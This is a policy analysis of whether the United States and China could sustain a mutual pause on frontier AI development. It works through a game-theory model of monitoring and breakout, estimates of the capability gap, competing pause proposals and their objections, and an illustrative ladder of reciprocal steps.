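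Let m be the monthly rate at which monitoring would expose a secret programme, and w the response window in months. A cheat escapes detection for the whole window with probability e^(−mw). If the monitors catch it in time, the other country restarts and both end up racing. Cheating doesn't pay if:

e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × P ≤ R

Rearranging gives the least monitoring that deters a breakout:

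m ≥ ln[(T − P) / (R − P)] / w = 0.383 / w

Monitoring also costs each country 27 × m, and neither will join if that exceeds its gain from avoiding a race, which is R − P, or 1.5. So m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The two conditions meet at a window of 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is shorter, adequate monitoring costs each country more than it gains from avoiding a race.

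| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed to deter | Payoff from the pause after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24, both governments would rather race, because continuing the pause is worth less to them than the 1.0 they would get from racing. The catch-up time reaches the critical window earlier, at month 18.9. That limit falls to month 14.8 if a government needs a month to restart after detecting a breakout.

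Matched safety research would extend the pause. Gan's simulations suggest that the risk of catastrophe during a pause falls by about a third if the follower does as much safety research as the leader and both verify it. Applying that cut to the assumed 10% risk raises the value of restraint from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating look slightly less attractive and monitoring slightly more worthwhile, so the critical window shrinks to 5.44 months and cooperation lasts until month 25.5.

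Cheaper monitoring helps even more. Halving its cost also halves the critical window, to 3.45 months, and keeps cooperation possible until at least month 31.8. Cooperation doesn't break down then, because Gan assumes a 36-month pause and too little of it remains for the follower to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule. If monitoring costs twice the original amount, the two countries can't reach an agreement.

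More evenly matched rivals have less time to respond. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. That is too short for an agreement at the original monitoring cost, but long enough at half that cost.

If the two countries are also equal in capability, whichever one cheats takes the lead immediately, so the prospects for an agreement depend on how big a lead would be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, no agreement is possible. If it takes 12 months, cooperation can last until month 12.4. China's progress towards equality would therefore make a bargain harder to keep, even though it might seem to make one fairer.

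### How much weight the numbers can bear

Gan describes his inputs as illustrative and says no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival and control. The results are sensitive to these inputs. If the payoff from successful cheating were 2.8 instead of 3.2, the critical window would fall to 3.3 months. If it were 5, the window would have to be 17.7 months, and no pause could begin.

Deterrence also has a weaker meaning in the model than in everyday language, because it only requires cheating to be unprofitable on average. At the start of the pause, the minimum monitoring needed for this would catch only 32% of breakouts in time, and a defence minister might not accept a 68% chance that a breakout would succeed. Catching 90% within a 12-month window would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country would pay for.

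The threat to restart may not be credible either. A race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe in the game but 80% in Gan's own simulations. At 80%, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout by racing. Its threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement then survives only until month 10.4. Taking the danger more seriously may therefore make a leader less able to deter a rival that is less concerned.

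The model includes the money spent on monitoring but leaves out losses from the secrets that monitoring might reveal, which is a serious omission for AI. If those losses grew with the amount of monitoring, they would have the same effect as a higher price for monitoring. A price 75% higher would be enough to prevent an agreement from the start.

Gan also assumes that both governments pay for a shared monitoring system that never raises a false alarm. Under parallel pledges without inspections, each side would have to match that detection rate using satellites, spies and whatever evidence its rival volunteered. The dates are therefore best treated as showing that the window shrinks, not as forecasting how long a pause would last.

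### The gap between American and Chinese models

The assumed six-month lag is at least plausible. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the gap at several months or more.

Reports disagree about whether the gap between American and Chinese AI is narrowing. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned China Daily, said the performance gap had shrunk to a record low of around 3%, a figure that can't easily be converted into months. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months. It cites American export controls, Chinese chips that are still maturing and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's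 answers).

None of these figures measures how long China would need to catch up if the United States stopped. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) say it is better to ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate China's homegrown capabilities from those it derives from the United States, for example through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. The more China depends on the derived capabilities, the longer an American pause could safely last. The AI Futures Project similarly expects a domestic American slowdown to slow China too, because China would have less to copy.

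Data on compute suggest that Gan's follower may be too weak. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers, Minimax and Zhipu AI, combined. Gan's follower does research as if it had only 1.7% of the leader's compute. With 10%, it would work about 32% as fast as the leader. In Gan's results, a follower working 27% as fast catches up in 9.1 months and allows cooperation until month 8, while one working 42% as fast catches up in 7.6 months and allows cooperation until month 2.5. At 32%, a pause might be sustainable for only about half a year. This comparison is rough because it covers only three companies, and larger Chinese firms such as Alibaba may have more compute.

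A lag of a given length leaves a developer further behind when progress is faster. Epoch AI calculates that the best models have gained 14 points a year on its capabilities index since September 2024, compared with six for models that don't use step-by-step reasoning. At the faster rate, a seven-month lag equals about eight points. If progress doubled in speed, a rival could fall that far behind in three and a half months.

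### When a few months could be decisive

The most serious danger is that AI speeds up AI research so much that a small lead becomes permanent. A country that cheated could use its improved models to design still better ones while its rival restarted with older models. Deterrence in Gan's game depends on whether the honest side can restore an even contest after it detects a breakout. If it can't, early detection doesn't help, and in the repeated game even a one-period lag is too long.

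On Gan's growth path, reaching the final level of capability takes about 15 months at full speed. If two equal countries pause when their models are halfway there, either could cover the remaining half in about three months. Even with the most monitoring that both would pay for in his example, the chance of discovering a secret programme in that time is only about 15%.

The AI Futures Project would prefer to slow down late in AI development, when the risks are greater and capable models can help with safety research, but that is also when a rival could break out fastest. An earlier pause would be easier to sustain but might achieve less.

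*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half thought technological progress had at least an even chance of becoming over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks, though expert opinion does not settle how likely such acceleration is. Some analysts worry that the first country to reach superintelligence could find its rival's missile submarines or build an impenetrable missile defence, undermining nuclear deterrence. Rendall and colleagues add that such fears, even if unfounded, could make governments quicker to attack in a crisis. The same fears could make a government abandon a pause at the first ambiguous sign of cheating.

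Other scholars doubt that a few months would matter so much. Rendall and colleagues report that James Fearon argues countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and that others think espionage would soon erase any lead. An invention also has to pass through procurement, production and training before it changes a military balance. China's strategy, as Brookings describes it, seems to fit this view, since officials there care more about using AI throughout the economy than about reaching human-level AI first.

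Gan's model also offers some support. In it, a follower that cheated from the first day of a 36-month pause would overtake the waiting leader, but the leader would still finish first, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster. The breakout would succeed only if a temporary lead were valuable in itself.

The argument about slow adoption is strongest for weapons that have to be physically built. It is much weaker for cyberattacks, which a country could launch as soon as its model was good enough. Espionage is an uncertain safeguard, because a government secretly breaking a pause would guard its laboratories closely. The sceptics are probably right that a lead of a few months would not bring world domination at today's pace of progress, but that could change within a single pause if AI took over most of the research.

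### How a pause should end

Governments will be more willing to start a pause if they know how they can leave it. Finke's July 2026 paper examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none set specific criteria for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. Most explain only how a single country can withdraw.

The paper describes a hypothetical agreement between NATO countries and China to cap the compute used to train a model, in a scenario where the United States is about seven months ahead. Each increase in the cap would be a partial exit. Finke would judge the conditions for raising the cap mainly by whether they reflect the true level of risk, and then by how well they preserve national sovereignty, how easily the parties can verify them and whether they have worked in other treaties.

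Every simple rule for ending a pause has a weakness. A fixed end date is clear, but companies that expect the limit to lapse can spend the final months preparing to race. A panel of experts could decide when AI is safe enough, but governments might disagree with the panel or dislike handing over the decision. A right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances protects sovereignty, but other countries may dispute whether the circumstances qualify. For example, the United Nations doesn't recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

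Finke therefore recommends combining them. The cap would stay in place for a fixed period while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave earlier by giving four months' notice. That figure is based on the fastest data-centre construction so far. It is meant to let members stay ahead of an outsider that has acquired enough chips to match them and is starting to build. The notice period would be fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements.

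Governments making parallel pledges could borrow much of this without a treaty. Each could announce an end date, the conditions for renewal and a notice period. Eisenhower did much the same when he offered to suspend tests for a year at a time and later promised a warning before resuming. But a country planning a secret breakout would give no notice, and one that leaves openly may give little. Khrushchev gave less than two days' notice before resuming tests.

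A short, fixed-term pause offers better protection. In Gan's base case, the leader could pause for almost 12 months and still be ahead even if the follower cheated from the first day, so it could keep its lead without detecting the cheating. In the model, the global risk of catastrophe is 29% after such a one-sided pause, compared with 27% if both countries stop for a year and 80% if they race. These figures depend on the assumption that the danger from both countries ends once either completes its development. Without that assumption, the risk after a one-sided pause is 94%.

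Renewing the pledge would be harder, and the leader would first have to find out whether the follower had complied. If the follower had complied, the leader could safely wait only another 8.6 months, because both countries' compute would have grown. If the follower had cheated, the leader might have no margin left.

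## Proposals for reciprocal AI limits and the case against them

Most people who want to limit frontier AI agree that a deal between the United States and China would be best, but they disagree about what the United States should do until there is one. Some want it to stop first and hope China follows. Others want it to slow down only as far as its lead allows, or to put pressure on China until it agrees to a deal.

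### Pausing before there is a deal

The AI Futures Project has the boldest plan, which Lifland (2026) outlines in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China it was serious. It would then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while Washington looked for ways to slow China down.

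Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to build superintelligent AI safely, and the American lead is much shorter than that. On this view, only a joint slowdown can provide enough time, and a pause is the most convincing way to ask for one. A government that only wanted to trap its rival would be unlikely to halt work at its own most valuable companies.

Lifland's plan, like Charles Osgood's of 1962, starts without a promise from the other side, but its first step is very large, while Osgood's were small. Gorbachev also began with a large step when he stopped Soviet nuclear tests in 1985, and the United States did not match it in 19 months. American models have led Chinese ones by about seven months on average, so a president would have much less time than that to decide whether China was going to respond. China would also know that the United States would try to hold it back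 if it didn't respond, which could make the pause look like an ultimatum.

### Slowing down within the lead

Dario Amodei would slow AI development in the United States, using up part of its lead. In December he said the United States should pause completely only if China did too, according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). He called the chances of that "very low" but added that "we should try".

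The main attraction of Amodei's approach is that it doesn't depend on Chinese goodwill. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises his answer to worries about China as being that the United States has other ways to restrain it and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also supports three bills that would tighten controls on chips, and he does not want to give up the US lead altogether. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, argues that AI will soon be powerful enough to help authoritarian governments repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale.

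The most concrete part of his plan is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve its future models. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version. If that version stayed in place as AI took over the research, the delays would be about two weeks for AI research and four weeks for white-collar work. Postponing a large training run by six weeks while research continued would gain only two or three days. All these estimates are very uncertain.

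It is unclear whether the U.S. lead is long enough to absorb even these delays. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts it at only two to three months. If so, a five-month delay would more than erase the lead, unless Chinese developers also slowed down because they had less to copy.

### Throttling China to get a deal

A joint pause would freeze China in second place. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026, written with Simon Goldstein) argues that Beijing will never accept a deal that keeps it there permanently. On this view, the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle Chinese AI, for example by restricting access to chips, so that China prefers a mutual slowdown. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib 2025) had earlier proposed a gentler solution, a single laboratory backed by both countries.

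The repeated game described earlier shows why the threat could work. In the original example, restraint held even when cheating took six periods to detect. If throttling cuts China's racing payoff from 1 to 0, China still has reason to keep its side of the bargain with a lag of eight periods. A threat also helped in 2015, when China promised to stop stealing trade secrets while Obama was preparing sanctions.

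But the threat is weaker if the United States carries it out anyway. In November the Commerce Department began requiring licences for data centres in Malaysia and four other countries, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*. Malaysian sites had become an important source of computing power for Chinese companies. Washington could still offer to relax such rules in return for a slowdown, but Beijing would have to believe the offer. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes American policy as divided between making deals with China and enforcing the controls strictly, and predicts a course between the two. Such a course would make both the threat and the reward less credible.

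### Promising not to abuse a lead

China might mind being second in AI less if it did not fear what the leader would do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) proposes that the United States credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, even if it could do so easily. This promise would limit how the United States uses AI but not how it develops it. The proposal is mainly meant to prevent a war in which a frightened rival attacks before the United States becomes too strong.

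They acknowledge that such a promise would be hard to believe. A state that intended to break it would make the same promise, wait until it was dominant and then attack. The penalty for breaking the promise would have to outweigh whatever even an aggressive government could gain, and bad publicity probably wouldn't be enough. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary. The officials who made the promise may also be gone by the time it matters, and their successors may have different intentions.

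Patell and Guest therefore suggest adding practical safeguards, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern a model's behaviour. They also discuss more speculative technical measures that would make an attack difficult or impossible. They admit that these measures would not fully reassure a rival who was certain that the United States would gain overwhelming power and that it wanted to use it.

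Real rivals are less certain. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50% chance that AI can give any country such power, a 50% chance that the United States would gain it first if so, and a 50% chance that the United States would then threaten China's survival. The overall danger is 12.5%. If American safeguards halve the last of those three chances, the overall danger falls to about 6%, which might be enough to make a desperate attack unattractive. Some Americans would call the promise a concession, but Patell and Guest reply that avoiding a war with China serves American interests. They add that the United States sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability instead of victory.

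### Relying only on a verified agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, want far more than pledges. In their draft agreement of November 2025, they argue that a halt has to cover every country. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A US-China pause that nobody enforced in other countries might last a couple of years.

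The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require governments to approve and monitor smaller runs above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit, so the ban would cover new models much smaller than today's best. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site. Inspectors would have continuous physical access until reliable monitoring devices were ready. A council led by the United States and China would run the system, and members could sanction countries that stayed out or, if necessary, disrupt their projects.

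This is the only proposal that deals directly with hidden research and hidden chips, but it also has the greatest drawbacks. Scher and colleagues accept that it would end the American lead, could leak secrets and would mean losing some of AI's benefits. They think this is better than even a 10% chance of human extinction. They also admit that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, and describe how countries could approach it in stages. Lifland lists this kind of agreement among the deals that could follow a pause, so the two plans differ more in their first step than in their final goal.

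### Four objections and the best replies

Opponents of restraint mainly doubt that China would keep its word. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* calls Beijing's willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety low. Courts, employees and journalists would help enforce an American law, whereas the Chinese Communist Party could secretly exempt a favoured laboratory from its own rules. American companies might then stop while a Chinese project continued, much as the Soviet Union kept making biological weapons after the United States had given them up.

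One reply is that China may not want to cheat. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. That is false in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, but it becomes true if the danger is great enough. In Li Gan's model, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country. If p is the chance that one country's secret advance causes a catastrophe, undetected cheating is worth:

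(1 − p) × 5 − 0.8

Gan sets p at 20%, which makes cheating worth 3.2. If p is above 34%, cheating is worth less than restraint even if nobody finds out. Each country would still race if it expected the other to, but the problem would then be more about reassuring each other than about punishing cheating.

Chinese leaders have some reason to see this kind of danger. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that a rogue AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and that Beijing probably worries most about an accident at an American laboratory. But nobody knows what value Xi assigns to p, so the United States would also need protection against cheating, such as a short, fixed term.

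The administration already restricts American companies without getting anything from China in return. The Center for American Progress says the administration has used export controls to keep Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and that its secret licensing system exempts Chinese open-weight models. This weakens the claim that Washington could never accept one-sided limits, though it doesn't show that a pause would be safe.

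A second common objection is that a pause would give away the US lead. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the country could not have a moratorium without losing its edge to China, as Qi (2026) reported in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. A week earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

Vagle (2026) replies in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that this misreads Beijing's capabilities. The title refers to the late 1950s, when many Americans wrongly believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The Asia Society paper instead argues that AI has no finish line and that rivals will copy whatever the leader builds, as the Soviet Union did when it ended the American nuclear monopoly after four years.

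These replies don't fit together well. If China is too weak to overtake the United States, the United States can wait without losing its lead. If China is only two or three months behind, racing won't preserve the lead for long, but a one-sided pause can't last long either. Both replies support a short pause, but neither is a good argument for the United States stopping alone for years.

Pledges could also create false security. Politicians might cite a pledge as a reason to spend less on intelligence or defences, while the dangerous work moved out of sight. The best remedy is to treat a pledge as a reason to watch more closely and stay prepared, as Kennedy did after the 1963 test ban. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, thinks talks should aim for enough visibility to stop suspicion becoming an excuse for reckless acceleration. Pledges that produced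 no new information would not meet that aim.

Finally, easy promises could delay a treaty. Leaders who have already taken credit for a slowdown may not want to argue with their own companies about inspectors. The parallel cuts to tactical nuclear weapons in 1991 never led to a treaty on those weapons. Delay could be worse for AI, since Scher and colleagues expect monitoring to become harder as chips spread. But the parallel promises to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit led to a treaty within four years. And no AI treaty is close enough to completion for a pledge to delay it. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, points out that the two countries disagree about which AI risks are most serious. Governments can reduce the risk of delay by defining their terms from the start, which Bush and Gorbachev failed to do.

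### A ladder of steps, as an illustration

The following example, which no government has proposed, illustrates how Osgood's rules could apply to frontier AI. The United States would announce the whole series of steps, begin with those it could safely take alone, and let China choose how to reciprocate. It would take the larger steps only after China had reciprocated.

| Step | What the rival sees | Who can order it | How to undo it | Answer that would justify going further |
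|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Disclose training runs above 10²⁶ operations | A list to compare with satellite images and chip sales | US companies or Congress; the Chinese government | Stop publishing | A Chinese list of large runs or data centres without obvious gaps |
| 2. Report serious incidents and admit outside evaluators | Reports, partly redacted | US companies or Congress; the Chinese government | End access, though published reports stay public | Chinese incident reports, or outside tests of Chinese models |
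| 3. Train nothing above 10²⁷ operations for six months | New data centres and new models, but not the training | Probably Congress; the Chinese government | Restart within days | A similar Chinese cap and no sign of large hidden sites |
| 4. Keep new models out of AI research for 60 days | Almost nothing beyond evaluators' reports | Probably Congress; the Chinese government | Lift the rule at once | Confirmation by evaluators whom both governments accept |
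| 5. Cap the compute used for automated AI research | Roughly the total compute, but not its use | Probably Congress; the Chinese government | Move chips back to research within days | Proof from inside the data centres, which would justify renewing the cap |

A run of 10²⁶ operations would take 100,000 H100s about a month, so the first step would cover only very large projects. The president could encourage American companies to take the first two steps separately, without an agreement that might break competition law. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* describes how officials already use export controls to decide who may have a new model. But power over release probably does not extend to training, so the later steps would need a law.

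The first two steps would also address a Chinese demand. Before the September talks, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster said that the United States should investigate its own AI companies and submit them to outside audits before asking China to accept rules. The Center for American Progress suggested that American officials start by briefing their Chinese counterparts on the attack on Hugging Face and taking questions. It also argued that publishing research on controlling AI would be worthwhile even if China published nothing, because safer Chinese models would benefit everyone. The United States could therefore continue these steps for a year or more without Chinese reciprocation, as Osgood advised.

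China might well respond to the first two steps. It has already agreed to a channel for AI incidents, and reporting an incident requires little sacrifice. *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (Gewirtz and Sheehan, 2026) argued in September that neither country was ready to slow down but that they had plenty to discuss. These steps mostly involve discussion rather than slowing down.

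The ladder would probably stall at step 3, the first that slows anyone down. Congress would have to overcome opposition from Trump and investors. A six-month halt would use up most of a seven-month lead if China did not join. Beijing would probably see a cap as containment while chip controls stayed in place. Chinese experts quoted by Qi in the state-run Global Times already suspected both sides of the American debate of wanting to contain China. The Cold War record may not reassure Chinese officials either. When an American visitor in Beijing mentioned how the superpowers had learned to coordinate on nuclear weapons, his counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," as the visitor recounts in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*.

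Washington could improve the odds of reciprocal restraint by promising no new chip controls as long as China kept its own cap. The promise would be easy to check and valuable to Beijing, but it would also remove some of the protection that makes Americans willing to slow down. A serious accident could change both governments' calculations faster than any offer.

Even then, step 4 would be very hard to pass. A breach would be almost impossible to detect from outside, and a company would gain the most from cheating at this point because the new model could speed up work on its successor. To go further, the two governments would need monitoring inside each other's data centres and a negotiated agreement in place of parallel pledges.
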